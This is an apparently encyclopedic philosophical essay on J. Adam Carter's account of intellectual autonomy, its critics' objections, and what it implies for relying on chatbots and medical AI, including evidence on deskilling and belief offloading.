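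In Carter's account, the person must be responsible for what she does, meaning that her actions come from a mechanism that responds to reasons and that she owns. A mechanism responds to reasons if she would act differently when given good reasons to. She owns it if she reasonably sees herself as the source of what it produces and as a fair target for attitudes such as praise and blame.

How long someone has had the chip matters, just as time mattered for the Modafinil user, who gradually learned how the drug affected her. Someone who received a chip yesterday doesn't yet have know-how from it. She can acquire that know-how by learning when the chip misfires and compensating. Someone who has had the chip since birth can rely on it as the rest of us rely on our natural faculties.

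This verdict is compatible, despite seeming to conflict, with what Carter says about beliefs, where a thermometer implanted in infancy doesn't give knowledge. The infant in that example grows up unable to give up the beliefs the device produces, while the chip's owner has learned to correct the chip.

### Whether the condition is redundant

Several philosophers criticized the book in the journal *Inquiry*, and Carter replied there in *Autonomous knowledge: responses to my critics*, which the University of Glasgow lists among his 2026 publications.

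Pritchard has two objections. The first is that virtue theories of knowledge can already deal with the engineered cases, once we understand extended knowledge properly. If an implanted belief becomes integrated with the rest of a person's thinking, he thinks it becomes attributable to her own agency and is therefore autonomous. He anticipates that Carter might reply that only the way she acquired the belief matters, but finds this implausible.

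His second objection is that the word "belief" covers too much. In everyday speech we call delusions beliefs, but Pritchard thinks the theory of knowledge concerns a narrower kind. If Truetemp's thoughts about the temperature aren't of this kind, he fails the ordinary requirement that a person must believe what she knows, and no further condition is needed to explain why he lacks knowledge. The force of this objection depends on what the narrower kind is. If it includes only beliefs that come from the person's own agency, Pritchard has kept something very like Carter's condition and moved it into the definition of belief.

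Sylvan argues that the autonomy condition already follows from Sosa's theory. Sosa says that a belief is knowledge when its accuracy manifests the believer's competence. If a belief bypasses her competences when she forms it, its accuracy can't manifest them at that point. If she later examines the belief and keeps it, keeping it may manifest her competence. Sosa can therefore give the same verdicts as Carter, who took the notion of competence from him.

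Sylvan says it would be incoherent for Carter to imagine a device that satisfies Sosa's theory by force, just as it would be to imagine one that satisfies Carter's own condition by force.

The super-deluxe case supports Sylvan. In that case, Carter says, Truetemp has an ability that the device compels him to exercise. If a compelled exercise still counts as using a competence, the belief doesn't bypass Truetemp's competences, and Carter's condition wrongly counts it as autonomous. If it doesn't count, the belief already fails to be knowledge on Sosa's theory. Carter could avoid this dilemma by counting only the competences Truetemp had before the operation, but then he would need to explain how people can make new abilities their own, as he thinks the chip's owner does.

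This objection threatens the claim that the condition is independent more than the claim that knowledge requires autonomy. Sylvan agrees that autonomy is necessary for reflective knowledge, the kind that involves judgment. He is less sure that it is necessary for the "animal" knowledge we share with creatures that don't reflect. A cat that sees a bird has bypassed none of its competences, so its belief passes Carter's test. The test therefore allows cats to know things, but this raises the question of how much the test has to do with governing one's own thinking.

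### How one acquires a belief and why one keeps it

Sylvan also questions the story of Ann and Beth. If their minds are the same and Ann's belief manifests her rational capacities, then Beth's belief manifests hers too. So he thinks that either the case is impossible as Carter describes it or Beth knows who Cicero's scribe was. He adds that brainwashing can leave people with some knowledge, and gives the example of a loyal North Korean who trusts state television out of patriotism and learns about the local weather from it.

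But the viewer did hear the forecast, whereas Beth, if she is exactly like Ann, seems to remember reading a book she never read. This is a good reason to deny that she knows, but it may have nothing to do with autonomy. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 work, most philosophers have accepted that a justified true belief isn't knowledge if it is true by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. A true belief that rests on a false memory is similar. Sylvan complains more generally that Carter doesn't do enough to distinguish his autonomy condition from the conditions philosophers use to exclude lucky beliefs.

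Tweedt, by contrast, thinks the condition is too permissive. A device could rewire Truetemp's whole mind and make him drop beliefs when he meets strong evidence against them. Truetemp could then easily give up his temperature beliefs, so they would count as autonomous, although Carter says they aren't. Tweedt recommends keeping the part about bypassing and removing the part about giving up a belief.

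On Tweedt's proposal, beliefs that young children absorb before they have any competence to judge them could never become knowledge, however carefully they checked those beliefs as adults. It would be better to ask why the adult keeps the belief. Carter's Truetemp who examines the device and trusts it has done more than the autonomy condition requires, which is only that he be able to drop the belief. If Carter required people to keep an implanted belief through their own competence, he could handle both the adult and Tweedt's rewired Truetemp. Sylvan's version of Sosa's theory already includes this requirement, so the change would make the autonomy condition even less independent.

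### Beliefs that are partly one's own

Schwengerer accepts that knowledge requires autonomy, but argues that bypassing comes in degrees. His evidence is that people tend to believe what is easy to process. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that people more often judged statements such as "Lima is in Peru" true when the colour of the text made them easy to read against a white background. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) found that people rated unfamiliar sayings as more accurate when they rhymed, as in "Woes unite foes" compared with "Woes unite enemies".

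Schwengerer then compares two job seekers who constantly hear politicians use simple slogans to blame a recession for the lack of jobs. Tom thinks about the arguments, but he wouldn't have been convinced if the slogans had been harder to take in. Ella is an economist, and the arguments would have convinced her anyway. Both are now so confident that they would find it very hard to change their minds. Schwengerer says that if the explanation is correct, Ella knows the cause but Tom doesn't. Carter's condition can't distinguish them, because neither completely bypassed their competences. Schwengerer therefore adds that a person's competences must be enough on their own to settle whether she forms the belief.

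He admits that Tom may have been lucky, in which case the usual condition excluding lucky beliefs would exclude his. The amendment may also be too strict, because ease of processing can help a competence work as well as replace it. A student may follow a proof only because her teacher explained it clearly, but she surely still understands it.

Still, Schwengerer is right that Carter designed his condition for extreme cases. The person in the 2017 paper who picks from an app's menus would normally meet it, because she compares the options and can easily change her mind. Yet Carter thought her self-direction was in danger. Meeting the book's condition therefore does not guarantee that someone has the virtue described in the paper.

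### Children and know-how

The condition on know-how requires people to have a fairly sophisticated view of themselves. A two-year-old can stack blocks, but she probably has no view about whether she is a fair target for praise. Robertson (2024), in *A Problem for Autonomous Know-How*, argues that Carter's account risks implying that agents like her lack know-how. Carter saw the problem and appealed to work by Pritchard to answer it, but Robertson thinks this fails.

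Andrada notes that Carter applies his autonomy condition to skills produced by enhancement but not to skills that young children acquire in the ordinary way. She thinks the condition should apply to all know-how, and that young children can meet it. Her proposal is more consistent, since it is hard to see why autonomy should be part of what know-how is if most people's earliest skills don't need it. But the proposal works only if owning a skill takes less self-understanding than Carter's wording suggests.

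Tweedt worries that the same wording makes ownership too easy to fake. A device could convince a man that he is the source of his chess moves and give him reasons to think so. Tweedt suggests that Carter should require the man to actually be the source. He also doubts that autonomy is separate from skill, because learning when a chip misfires and adjusting for it looks like ordinary practice. A chess player who does this is getting better at chess, and it isn't clear that she is doing anything else to make the skill hers.

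### What autonomy is worth

Carter ends the book by asking why autonomous belief is valuable. He is trying to solve the value problem, which is to explain why knowledge is worth more than any of its parts, such as true belief. Drawing on Christine Korsgaard, he answers that autonomous beliefs are valuable because they help to make us the thinkers we are.

Nikolaj Pedersen and Peter Graham challenge Carter's treatment of value in *The self saves the day!* (2024). They aren't convinced that knowledge requires autonomous belief either, but grant it for the sake of argument, so their criticism applies even if Carter is right about Truetemp. Tweedt adds that if autonomy is part of justification or belief, Carter has explained the value of those rather than of a separate ingredient in knowledge.

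Sylvan prefers to explain the value of autonomous belief in terms of respect for truth. Carter objects that a belief could be autonomous even if the respect for truth it shows is not. Sylvan replies that nobody can be made to respect something, because imposed respect isn't real respect.

Sylvan's account works better for trivial beliefs. My belief about the number of tiles on the bathroom floor can be fully autonomous, but it does little to make me the thinker I am. If I counted the tiles carefully, however, I showed some respect for the truth.

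## What the argument implies for dependence on AI

Carter worked out his test on drugs, implants and search menus. He and Neil Levy take up AI in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, which MIT Press published in October 2026 and which anyone can read free online. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'How We Govern Our Minds Through Others'*, they argue that the kind of epistemic autonomy worth valuing requires dependence on other people and on tools and technology. (Epistemic autonomy is Carter's later name for intellectual autonomy.)

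In 2017 Carter argued that a self-directed thinker has to rely on others to know enough. According to the book, other people also contribute to the self-direction itself, because we manage our beliefs and attention through collaboration, trust and institutions. For example, a scientist whose colleagues talk her out of a hopeless project directs her research better than she would have alone.

The book discusses AI alongside hijacked attention, nudging, group collaboration and first-hand insight, and its arguments bear on teaching, the design of digital platforms and AI law. Its thesis is that autonomy requires some kinds of dependence. If this is right, using a chatbot doesn't in itself count against anyone's autonomy, but we still have to ask which kinds of dependence autonomy requires.

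Carter and Levy's project page at the University of Oxford suggests that deferring to others about facts seems much less problematic than deferring to them about values. By that standard, it is fine to believe that a vaccine is safe because a reliable source says so, but more worrying to believe on the same grounds that individual welfare should come second to the community's. The page's examples concern human experts, but the distinction seems to apply equally well to chatbots, which people ask about both facts and values.

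### Thinking with others

Levy had earlier wanted to drop the word "autonomy" for this virtue. In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) imagines a planet whose philosophers praise a virtue called "shouting down". They define it as refusing to listen to the right people at the right time, and say it often requires listening respectfully. They can make this definition fit every case, but the name still encourages people to interrupt.

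Levy thinks "intellectual autonomy" is almost as bad a name, because the virtue consists mostly in thinking with others and deferring to them well. He suspects that praise for autonomy supports slogans such as "do your own research". He would call the virtue "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from the philosopher Heather Battaly.

Before believing a claim, Levy's interdependent thinker considers whether the speaker seems competent, whether the experts agree, whether the speaker shares her values and whether the claim is plausible. Roberts and Wood set a stricter standard, requiring a person to understand the guidance she accepts. Levy objects that by their standard nobody could virtuously accept expert testimony without already being an expert.

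The new book's subtitle is *Epistemic Autonomy Beyond the Myth of Independence*, so Levy and Carter have kept the word "autonomy" but changed its meaning. This isn't much of a reversal for either of them. Carter had already written in *Brainpower* that the autonomy worth valuing "embraces (rather than opposes)" dependence. Levy had conceded that "interdependence" would be a poor name for the autonomy condition in Carter's 2022 book. He regarded that condition as a different notion because it concerns how someone acquired a belief and is little help to her in deciding how to think now.

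Levy's advice is harder to follow with chatbots than with people. People often hesitate when they don't know a subject well, and their colleagues know their record. A chatbot can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, and it can sound as though it shares any user's values. A user could therefore be as careful with a chatbot as with people and still be misled. She needs other evidence, such as tests of the chatbot's accuracy on the kind of question she is asking.

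### What offloading leaves us to achieve

Carter's 2018 paper on education offers another way to decide what to delegate, based on the value of a person's "freedom to achieve".

Virtue reliabilism suggests a natural reading of this phrase as the freedom to succeed through one's own abilities. A student who gets a chatbot to write her proof has a correct proof, but finding it wasn't her achievement. A mathematician who leaves routine algebra to a computer so that she can work on a harder theorem gives up a small achievement for the chance of a larger one.

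On this reading, we can delegate a task as long as we remain able to achieve other worthwhile things. This limit would be stricter for students than for experts. The mathematician already has the abilities she needs for the harder theorem, but the student may need to write easy proofs herself to acquire them.

People now delegate actions as well as thinking to AI. The University of Glasgow lists a 2026 paper by Carter, *Who acts when the machine decides?*, on intentional action and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks for their users). Carter and Andrada (2024) provide some background in *Intentional action, knowledge, and cognitive extension*, starting from the idea that people who act intentionally know what they are doing. They argue that theories which explain our control over our actions through knowledge fit better with extended cognition than philosophers had appreciated.

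Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to sort out her savings, and it moves them into a fund she has never heard of. If acting intentionally requires knowing what one is doing, she intentionally delegated the decision but didn't intentionally choose the fund. She might count as having chosen it intentionally if the agent were part of her own mind, but that is implausible because she has no idea what it is doing.

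### A doctor and her AI system

The next example applies the test from Carter's 2017 paper, though the example is not his. A doctor reads chest scans with an AI system that marks possible cancers. She spent years reading scans without help and still does so often enough to stay good at it.

The system is on every computer she uses for this work, so it is accessible. She trusts it by default, but looks again when it marks what she recognizes as an old scar. She has good grounds for thinking it reliable, because she has compared its marks with her own readings and with the results of later biopsies. She therefore meets the ownership condition, and she knows roughly which kinds of spot the system gets wrong. She resembles the enlightened users in Carter's paper, and her reliance does not seem to threaten her self-direction.

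Suppose she stops reading scans unaided, and after ten years she can no longer do it. The system is as accessible as before, and she trusts it even more readily. Whether she still meets the ownership condition depends on why she trusts it. If her only reason is that its reports look convincing, she is in the same position as the neuromedia users who could check their implants only by consulting them. But if her hospital regularly compares the system's results with biopsies and tells her how accurate they were, she has independent grounds for trusting it.

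The doctor has still lost the ability to notice when the system is going wrong on the scan in front of her. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images, and the system starts missing small tumours. A doctor who had kept her skill might notice within days, but this doctor will find out only when the hospital next checks the system. How well she owns the results now depends on how often other people test it.

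The marks also influence where she looks. A system trained only to find cancer won't mark a broken rib, so a doctor who goes from mark to mark may miss one. Like Carter's enlightened menu user, a doctor who has lost the skill can learn how her tool steers her, for instance by reading in the manual that it ignores ribs. But she can no longer examine the ribs herself. Knowing about a tool's influence is sometimes not enough to escape it, and in such cases losing a skill does reduce self-direction.

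### When the system is better than the doctor

This raises a harder problem for the doctor who kept her skill. If the system is more accurate than she is, it may seem that her checks are worthless and that she should accept its output.

Suppose, for illustration, that the system reads 99% of scans correctly and the doctor 90%, that each scan needs a yes or no answer, and that their mistakes are independent. In 10,000 scans, the system makes 100 mistakes and the doctor makes 1,000. They disagree on 1,080 scans, and the system is right in 990 of these and the doctor in the other 90. If she overruled the system whenever they disagreed, she would be wrong eleven times out of twelve.

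But those 1,080 scans contain 90 of the system's 100 mistakes, whereas 1,080 scans chosen at random would contain only about 11. If the hospital sends the disputed scans to another specialist or orders further tests, it can catch many mistakes it would otherwise miss. So the doctor's readings are still very useful, even though she should usually defer to the system when they disagree.

Her readings would stop being useful if she lost her skill entirely. If she were only guessing, she would disagree with the system about half of all scans, and those scans would contain about half of its mistakes, so her disagreements would be no better at finding mistakes than choosing scans at random. Her readings also become less useful if her mistakes resemble the system's. Some overlap is likely because some scans are hard for everyone, and more is likely if she sees the system's answer first or learned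 to read scans from it.

A system's results can be evidence of its reliability even when no person can usefully check its individual answers. Biopsies and later illness show whether the system read a scan correctly, and people can count its successes without being better at reading scans than it is. A long record of this kind seems enough to meet Carter's ownership condition. We have much less evidence when nothing later settles who was right, as with many questions about values, which is a further reason to be more careful about deferring to AI on them.

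### Evidence on fading skills

There is some evidence that real doctors lose their skill as the imaginary one does. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that began using AI at the end of 2021 to help find growths in the bowel. The centres then did some colonoscopies with AI and some without, depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after.

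The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% in the 648 later ones. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of six percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The drop is large for such a short period, but the study can't show that AI caused it. The researchers didn't assign some doctors to use AI and others to go without, so another change during the same period may explain the drop. Workload is one possibility, since the centres did many more colonoscopies in the later period, counting those done with AI. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered their skill if they had stopped using AI.

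The evidence about learners is mixed. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students tended to learn more from AI that explained things or gave them practice than from AI that did their work, though neither kind of use reliably helped. This fits Carter's view that how we depend on a tool matters more than whether we do. But the review was about gaining skills, so it offers little evidence about whether experts lose theirs.

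Even if skills do fade, that doesn't mean everyone should keep practising them. In *Outsourcing Without Fear?*, Levy considers the proposal that we should preserve general-purpose capacities, those useful in almost any situation. He would happily let a brain implant translate Sanskrit, because reading Sanskrit isn't one of them. Reading scans presumably isn't either, so this proposal would allow the doctor to let her skill fade.

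Levy doubts that even general-purpose capacities would save most of us if our networks failed. He mentions the explorers Burke and Wills, whose expedition lost members because they didn't know how to prepare the nardoo plant as food. They may have reasoned excellently, but they lacked knowledge that others had built up over generations. He concludes that we should worry less about relying on networks and focus more on building redundancy into them.

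For AI in medicine, this suggests that a hospital should make sure at least some of its doctors can read scans without AI, so that they can check the system for the rest. This would take less training than keeping up everyone's skills, and it fits Carter and Levy's view that we govern our thinking partly through institutions. But the other doctors would have to trust the few who can check, and would struggle to tell if those few were getting worse at it.

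### Beliefs that come from a chatbot

Scans raise factual questions with answers that someone can eventually check. People also talk to chatbots about politics, religion and their relationships. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that this can lead to "belief offloading", a special case of cognitive offloading in which a person hands over the forming or keeping of a belief. They give three conditions:

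- **Uptake.** The person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the AI system presented or recommended it.
- **Formation.** She reasons from the belief or acts on it.
- **Integration.** The belief stays with her and continues to guide what she thinks and does.

In one of their examples, someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with a romantic partner. If the chatbot only helps with the wording, this is ordinary cognitive offloading. But the chatbot may also suggest that the partner has been inconsiderate. The user comes to believe that the partner doesn't respect them, starts an argument, and goes on to interpret the relationship based on that belief.

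Guingrich and colleagues distinguish belief offloading from delegation, in which a person asks an AI system to do research but decides for herself what to believe. They add that a person who is offloading may feel fully autonomous, because the uptake condition concerns what caused her belief and she may not know the cause. Carter reached a similar conclusion about the menu user.

Their account is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often belief offloading happens. It also doesn't separate good reliance from bad. The doctor who can't read scans but has excellent evidence that her system is reliable meets all three conditions when she believes that a patient has cancer mainly because the system says so, acts on this belief, and keeps it. Yet her belief is at least as well founded as most of what people learn from experts.

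Guingrich and colleagues say that an AI system differs from an ordinary informant because it generates a claim the user wouldn't have come up with, instead of passing on a belief someone already holds. But a good teacher also comes up with arguments her students wouldn't have thought of. Whether the belief is the user's own seems to depend more on her grounds for accepting it. Guingrich and colleagues list the minimal condition for owning a belief as a question for future research, and Carter's ownership condition is one possible answer. Under his condition, the doctor's belief would be her own, but the belief of the user who accepted a chatbot's opinion of a partner would not, since that opinion was based only on one side's complaints.

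Carter's test doesn't address a further problem. Millions of people use the same few chatbots, so a change to one of them could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction. Each person might have good grounds for trusting the chatbot, and so pass Carter's test, but they would be much less able to correct one another.

Levy admitted that a network of independent thinkers might be the one benefit that autonomy provides and interdependence doesn't, but he replied that institutions such as peer review can encourage useful dissent. This reply is weaker if the reviewers have all consulted the same chatbot, just as a second doctor's opinion is worth less if she makes the same mistakes as the first.

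### Autonomy by degrees

Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, treat autonomy as a matter of degree and give four typical features of an autonomous thinker: she figures things out herself, trusts others for good reasons, forms beliefs without bypassing her cognitive competences, and believes conscientiously. The third is close to the condition in Carter's 2022 book, but here it is one of several features and can be present to different degrees.

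They illustrate the view with Agnes, who uses the writing assistant Grammarly. At nine years old she has minimal autonomy when she uses it, but as a professional editor she has a lot. Carter's test supports a similar conclusion, since the editor can tell a good correction from a bad one and the child often can't. The graded view also makes it easier to describe the doctor who lost her skill. She does badly at figuring things out herself but may do well at trusting for good reasons, so we don't have to decide whether she is simply autonomous or not.

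Bracker and van Woudenberg count figuring things out oneself as part of autonomy, so on their view she becomes less autonomous in one respect as soon as she stops reading scans, however good her reasons for trusting the system. For Carter, handing over the task matters only if it damages her capacity to direct her own thinking. His view seems better for skills like the comptometer operator's, which people lost without becoming any less able to think for themselves. Bracker and van Woudenberg's graded view is better for education, where the purpose of a task is often for students to figure something out themselves.

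Bracker and van Woudenberg also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people keep believing they are competent while they become dependent on a tool. This is a particular danger for Carter's enlightened users, whose autonomy depends on being able to check their tools. The editor might use Grammarly for ten years and still believe, wrongly, that she could do without it. She wouldn't discover her mistake by using Grammarly more carefully, but she could discover it by occasionally editing a few pages without it and asking a colleague to look for what she missed.
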